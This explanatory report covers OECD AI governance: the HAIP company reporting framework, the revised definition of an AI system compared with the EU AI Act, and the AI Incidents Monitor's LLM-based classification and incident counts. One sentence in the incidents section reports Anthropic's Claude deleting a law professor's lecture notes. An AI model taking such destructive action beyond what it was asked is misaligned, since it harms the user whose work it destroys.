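The G7 took a different approach to checking its code and asked organisations to describe their own practices. In the Trento Declaration of March 2024, G7 ministers committed to monitoring how organisations applied the code, with the OECD's support. The OECD drafted a questionnaire and tested it with 20 organisations from 10 countries between 9 July and 6 September, according to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*. The finished version, the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Reporting Framework, opened on 7 February 2025. It had 39 questions under seven themes, ranging from how an organisation identifies risks to how it tells users that content is AI-generated.

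Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) names 13 companies that had agreed to take part, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The OECD publishes each report in full under the name of the organisation that submitted it, but does not grade the reports. Inside Global Tech's *OECD launches voluntary reporting framework on AI risk management practices* (2025) points out that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code.

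The OECD published the first 19 reports at the beginning of May 2025, and by late November there were 24. Japanese organisations wrote nine of these and American ones seven. Canada and Germany had two each, while Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea had one each. France, Italy and the UK, three of the seven countries behind the code, had none. The OECD gives a final figure of 25 for 2025. *Inside AI risk management* (OECD, 2026) says the organisation's 2025 analysis covered all 25, but the OECD's page on the analysis gives the number as 20.

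In that analysis, the OECD (2025) found that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure, and that many organisations were using increasingly sophisticated methods, such as adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful or unintended output. The evidence came from the organisations' own accounts, so the findings describe what they reported doing.

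Bogen and Kerry's group, which included researchers at the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, read 24 of the reports, surveyed 110 people in the AI community and interviewed some of those involved. They thought the framework was valuable, partly because filling it in made organisations clarify who was responsible for what. But they found most answers too general to verify. Organisations often didn't distinguish current practices from plans, and they described safety tests but rarely gave error rates or other results. Some of the companies under the most public scrutiny answered by linking to documents they had already published, which they can later change or delete.

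This was partly because many questions only required an organisation to say whether it did something, without giving details. A company could answer a question about privacy by saying that it had a privacy policy. The reports were also hard to compare. They ran from 9 to 60 pages, and 13 organisations described company-wide practices while ten mixed these with details of particular models. Bogen and colleagues recommended clearer questions, more numbers and a statement of which parts an independent auditor had checked. Of these, an audit would most help outsiders check whether a company keeps its word, but it would also be the most expensive. An organisation that finds an audit too expensive or too revealing can stop reporting.

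Organisations had varied reasons for taking part. University of Tokyo researchers interviewed 11 of the first 19 participants, mostly Japanese companies, and their findings appeared on the blog in *The HAIP reporting framework*. The researchers identified five audiences that companies had in mind, including international bodies and policymakers. A report written for policymakers won't necessarily help a customer decide which model to buy. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped develop the framework submitted a report.

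### The 2026 version

The OECD launched HAIP 2.0 on 28 May 2026. The new version distinguishes between organisations that develop models, those that build applications and those that only deploy them, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to it. Several questions now combine tick boxes with written explanations, so readers can count how many organisations report a given practice. This partly addresses the complaint about comparison but does little for verification, since ticking a box takes even less effort than writing a vague paragraph.

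By the launch, more than 50 organisations had pledged to report, according to the OECD (2026). They included OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, many small French firms and a preparatory school. Mistral AI also pledged, three years after Arthur Mensch had argued against regulating foundation models. Between June and September the OECD received 31 reports, more than in the whole of 2025 but well short of the number of pledges. The OECD had asked for reports by 1 September for its next analysis, but now accepts them until 15 January 2027.

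The new format's first results on AI agents appeared in the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, posted on 1 December 2026. Russo and Eunseo Dana Choi found that 26 of 31 organisations build or deploy agents. Twenty of the 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks. The other six may have practices they didn't mention, but customers and journalists now know which organisations to ask. Only eight organisations described looking beyond the model to the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach, where much of the danger lies when an agent can send emails or spend money.

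Reporting should take the least work for companies that already have to satisfy EU regulators. In the guest post *Bridging frameworks*, published in September 2026, Charbel-Raphael Ségerie and Jonathan Salter cite a comparison by the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a French AI safety organisation. It found that 80% of the questions in HAIP 2.0 concern matters that the EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose AI also cover. Of those questions, 58% had strong or partial alignment with the EU requirements, or a little under half of the whole questionnaire. Ségerie and Salter conclude that companies can reuse much of their EU paperwork. A HAIP report also makes public some of the evidence that companies prepare to comply with the law.

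## The definitions of an AI system and an AI incident, and the incidents monitor

The OECD AI Principles apply to AI systems, so the scope of governments' commitments under them depends on how that term is defined. The OECD Council defined it in 2019 and redefined it in November 2023, as the EU was finishing its AI Act. When the OECD announced the new wording on LinkedIn, it received an unprecedented number of comments. The OECD responded on the blog on 29 November with *Updates to the OECD's definition of an AI system explained*. The post argued that governments need a definition before they can regulate AI, and that a shared definition lets the rules of different countries work together. One aim of the revision was to align the wording with EU and Japanese rules.

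### What changed in 2023

Each definition reads down its column:

| Part | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | "a machine-based system that can" | "a machine-based system that" |
| Objectives | "for a given set of human-defined objectives" | "for explicit or implicit objectives" |
| Process | "make" | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs such as" |
| Outputs | "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" |
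| Effect | "influencing real or virtual environments" | "that can influence physical or virtual environments" |
| Variation | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" |

The OECD (2024) followed the November post with an explanatory memorandum on 5 March 2024. Another AI Wonk post, the OECD's *What is AI?*, sets out the memorandum's main points.

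The phrase "human-defined" suited a chess program that developers had told to win, but it suited language models badly, because developers train them to predict the next word in human writing and may not know what other objectives the models pick up. Objectives can also be implicit in rules. A driving system's code may include the rule "if the traffic light is red, stop" without stating that the purpose is to avoid accidents. The OECD still holds that a human starts every development process and that humans are responsible for harm.

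The phrase "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" describes where a system's outputs come from, which the 2019 text did not. Input includes the data, rules and code used in development and the prompts or search queries the system receives later. Inference usually means the step from an input to an output, but in the memorandum it also covers deriving a model from data during development.

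The word "content" makes clear that the definition covers generative AI. A lawyer could have argued that the earlier wording already did, because a chatbot's answer is a long series of predictions, but that argument is now unnecessary. Replacing "real" with "physical" mostly gives a clearer contrast with "virtual", since people can lose real money in a virtual environment.

Adaptiveness covers systems that keep changing in use, such as speech recognition that adjusts to one person's voice. It matters to regulators because a safety test before release may reveal little about a system that has since changed. Developers would need assurance about every future version, which is much harder to get. A system doesn't have to adapt to count as AI, because the definition mentions adaptiveness only as a way in which systems vary.

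### Four hard cases

An ordinary thermostat switches the heating on when a room falls below 19°C. It takes an input, has the implicit objective of keeping people warm and changes a physical environment. An engineer worked out its rule in advance, so it doesn't seem to infer how to do anything, but it qualifies as an AI system if any step from input to output counts as inference. Its rule is also hard to distinguish from the driving system's rule about red lights.

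A hand-written rule system has a better claim to count as AI. A benefits office, for example, might encode several hundred rules about income, age and disability in a program that combines them to decide who gets help. The memorandum covers this kind of system, called symbolic AI, in which people supply the knowledge and the system reasons with it. The OECD gives the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Engineers gave it the rules of chess, but it found good moves largely by working out how the game might continue. A program that checks a single income limit does far less reasoning, but the OECD sets no minimum amount of reasoning.

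Linear regression falls within the OECD's wording more clearly, although many people who use it would not call it AI. To predict house prices from floor area, for example, a program fits the line

price = a + b × area

to past sales, choosing the values of a and b that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. It has an explicit objective, derives a model from data and produces predictions that a bank could use to decide on a mortgage.

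A chatbot clearly fits the definition of an AI system. It infers from a prompt how to produce content, and its objectives are partly implicit in its training data. It still qualifies even if its developer never updates the model after release.

The thermostat shows the definition's main weakness, which is that the word "infers" does not clearly separate AI from other software. The OECD accepts this, writing that there is "no clear red line but a continuum". It notes that people stopped thinking of optical character recognition as AI, though the software still uses textbook AI methods. The OECD wanted an inclusive definition because simple systems can also be risky, and it expects governments to add criteria when they use the definition for a particular purpose.

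That is a good answer for a Recommendation that nobody can enforce, because little happens if a government applies the Principles to a thermostat by mistake. It is less useful to a company that could be fined under the AI Act and needs to know whether the law covers its product.

### The EU's narrower reading

In November 2023 Digital Watch's *OECD's updated AI definition paves the way for EU's comprehensive AI regulation* reported that the OECD expected the EU to adopt its wording. Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act uses the same text on objectives, inference, outputs and environments, but requires a system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The OECD had just dropped the words "designed to operate", and its definition mentions autonomy only to describe how systems differ. The EU requires an AI system to have some autonomy, but so little that a system that needs a person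 to type in its inputs can still meet the requirement.

The bigger difference is in recital 12, an explanatory passage of the Act, which excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) tries to turn this into workable advice. Applied to the same four cases, with the thermostat and the benefits program as inferences from its general categories, the results are roughly these:

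| System | OECD wording and memorandum | EU Act and guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat with a fixed rule | Unclear | Outside |
| Hand-written rules | Inside if the system reasons with them | Expert systems inside, fixed instructions outside |
| Linear regression | Inside | Outside, at least for established uses |
| Chatbot | Inside | Inside |

Some of these distinctions are hard to defend. The European Commission says the ability to infer is the "key, indispensable condition" for AI. It concedes that regression models can infer, but excludes them because they don't go beyond "basic data processing". It counts a method's long use as one sign of such processing. But the age of a method has little to do with the harm it can cause, and a lender using a decades-old formula can still wrongly refuse someone a loan.

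The guidelines are also unclear about chess programs. They list early medical expert systems and search methods in general as AI, but they give a chess program that searches through possible moves as an example of a classical technique that may fall outside the definition. Deep Blue, one of the OECD's examples of AI, was such a program, so it may not count as AI in the EU.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The European Commission also warns against applying the definition mechanically. The definition often makes little practical difference, because the Act places no obligations on the vast majority of AI systems. A company with a harmless product usually doesn't need to decide whether it counts as AI. Unclear cases matter most when a product uses old or simple methods for a sensitive purpose, because a company that successfully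 argues the product isn't AI avoids the Act's requirements for AI systems.

### A monitor before a definition

The OECD was also trying to define an AI incident. *The OECD AI Incidents Monitor*, posted on the blog on 14 November 2023, introduced the monitor (AIM). According to the OECD, a media monitoring platform scanned 150,000 news sources and collected over a million stories a day. An AI system picked out the incidents and sorted them by type of harm, severity, sector, country and the kind of people affected. Users could choose to see only stories about future threats.

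The OECD opened the monitor before it had agreed on a definition of an AI incident. In October, *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition* (Perset, Aranda and colleagues, 2023) reviewed how other fields define incidents, but offered only an early working definition that was still under review. The definition covered events in which an AI system harmed people, property or the environment, or infringed human rights.

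They built the monitor at the same time so that real cases would provide a "reality check" on whether a definition worked. A committee that drafts without cases can easily miss important ones. But software can't find incidents without some criteria for what counts as one, so the first year's figures rest on provisional criteria that governments had not agreed on.

The agreed version came in May 2024. An AI incident, as Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, define it, is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm:

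- injury or harm to people's health, including mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The related terms depend on how severe the harm is and whether it has happened yet:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| AI hazard | An event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident, including a near miss |
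| Serious AI hazard | An event that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster |
| AI incident | An event that leads to harm |
| Serious AI incident | One that causes death or other serious harm |
| AI disaster | A serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope |

### Do job losses count?

Two of the November post's three examples of AI incidents fit the later definition fairly well. Algorithms that discriminate by gender or race can violate human rights. Systems that manipulate what people believe or how they vote may also violate them, since Perset and Aranda place disinformation under fundamental rights. They place harm to elections under infrastructure or communities, depending on the country.

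The third example was AI taking over skilled jobs and raising unemployment in some sectors. If a company replaces 50 translators with software and skips a consultation that the law requires, it has breached their labour rights and the case is an incident. But Perset and Aranda also count financial harm as harm to property, so even a lawful redundancy would be an incident, because the translators lose their income. A rival agency's loss of customers to cheaper software may be one too. The definition therefore covers the post's example, but it also covers a great deal of ordinary economic change.

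In November 2026 the OECD's *AIM* page listed a plan by the airline Qantas to cut 850 jobs in Australia and outsource work to Accenture in India, partly because of AI. The monitor's software labelled this an incident, on the grounds that AI had "directly led to a violation of labor rights". Its summary mentions no law that Qantas had broken, and the cuts had not yet happened. "Hazard" would have been a better label until people lost their jobs. After that, "incident" would have fit, but financial harm would have been a better reason for it. On the same day the software labelled as a hazard a forecast that AI could eliminate 800,000 jobs in Germany over 15 years. That fits the definition of a hazard, although the forecast also included new jobs elsewhere.

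Other entries are stranger. The software counted it as an incident when Anthropic's Claude deleted a law professor's lecture notes, which the professor later recovered. It counted Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data centre components as a hazard. The summary of an entry about cybercrime in Hyderabad describes significant financial fraud, but the explanation below it justifies the label "hazard" by the absence of actual harm. The OECD warns on the page against reporting this information as its official view.

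### How the software decides

Until November 2024 the OECD used older machine learning techniques to find incidents. It then switched to large language models, as the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains:

1. A news service called Event Registry groups articles about the same event and passes on events with AI-related tags.
2. A small model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
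3. The models then classify the individual articles, and the most common label wins. If two of an incident's three articles describe a hazard, the event becomes a hazard.
4. Another model, o3-mini, writes the title and summary and adds details such as the type of harm, using three articles from different outlets.
5. The software compares the new summary with older ones and finds the ten most similar. The o3-mini model decides whether any of them describe the same event.

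To compare the summaries, the software turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then calculates the cosine similarity of two vectors u and v, which is the cosine of the angle between them, (u · v) / (|u| |v|). A value near 1 means the summaries are very similar.

Checking the articles as well as the summary should catch some mistakes, but the models rely on what journalists wrote, and the OECD doesn't verify the stories. It also collects articles for only four days after an event, so later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event. A crash in March and a lawsuit over it in June could therefore count as two events.

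The entries from November 2026 also mention categories such as "beneficial use" that are missing from the published method, so the OECD has probably changed the system since describing it. The volume of news processed is uncertain too. According to the methodology page, Event Registry processes 150,000 *articles* a day, whereas the 2023 post gave 150,000 *sources* and over a million stories.

### More reports, or more harm?

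In November 2023 the OECD wrote that AI incidents were "increasing rapidly worldwide", and used the growth in generative AI incidents since ChatGPT's release to illustrate the monitor. But a count based on news reports depends on how much the press covers as well as on how much harm occurs. If AI causes 1,000 harmful events a year and the press covers 5% of them, the monitor can find 50. If coverage rises to 10% the next year, it can find 100, even though the number of harmful events is the same. ChatGPT made AI a much bigger story, so some increase in coverage was almost certain.

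The post acknowledged that there was little data and that incidents in the media were "only the tip of the iceberg". This means the count is too low, but the post didn't address the possibility that the share of incidents that the media reported had changed, which would make the trend misleading. The OECD's later overview, *AI Incidents*, also accepts that media cases are probably a small subset, yet describes an "exponential increase" in incidents.

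The OECD has since offered a more careful measure, which is incidents as a share of all AI-related events in the news. At a conference in January 2026, the OECD (2026) reported that the number of incidents was rising but the share was stable. By November it said on AIM's front page that the share had fallen. This is good evidence that growing interest in AI explains much of the rise in incidents. It doesn't show that AI is becoming safer, because a surge in stories about new products would lower the share even if harm were increasing.

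AIM listed about 16,379 incidents and hazards in mid-July 2026, according to the OECD, and about 18,935 by 10 November. That is an average increase of roughly 21 a day. The methodology page gives the daily average as about 10 in one place and 30 in another. The increase may also include older cases, since the OECD has been using the new method to reclassify those it collected before November 2024.

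Incident counts depend heavily on how a database collects its cases. The AI Incident Database, whose editors review each case before including it, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. AIM recorded 435 in January 2026 alone, according to AI News, citing Stanford University's AI Index. The AI Incident Database's count also depends on how much its editors search. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that some of the 109 cases added between February and April came from searches for incidents the database had missed, especially outside the English-language press.

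AIM is more useful for finding examples and seeing which subjects attract attention. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and tracks whether each theme's share of coverage is rising, falling or coming and going. A regulator worried about deepfakes can use the monitor to find cases from many countries. However, the monitor can also record a trend as if it were a single event. One entry, the OECD's *Dramatic Surge in Deepfake AI Harms in 2025* (2025), covers a year of deepfakes, whose number had grown by nearly 900%.

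### Letting people report incidents

The OECD has planned since 2023 to supplement the news with reports from the public, court rulings and regulators' decisions. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out what a report should contain. They collected 88 possible criteria from AIM, the AI Incident Database, the OECD's portal on product recalls and its framework for classifying AI systems. They kept ten that appeared in at least three of these sources and added 19 others they considered useful.

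Only seven are mandatory: a title, a description, supporting material, information about the person reporting, the severity, the type of harm and the AI system's connection to the incident. The last should help with cases like Qantas, because the person reporting has to say whether AI was the direct cause, a contributing factor or something less direct, such as a tool that someone misused. AIM's software tends to label AI's role "pivotal" without further detail.

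A short mandatory part makes it easier for someone without inside knowledge to report harm. But the date, the country, the AI system's name and the company behind it are optional, so a regulator might be unable to identify the product from a valid report. Perset and colleagues let national authorities make more of the criteria mandatory, and intend the framework to complement national reporting rules. The OECD's methodology page still lists public submissions to AIM as under development.
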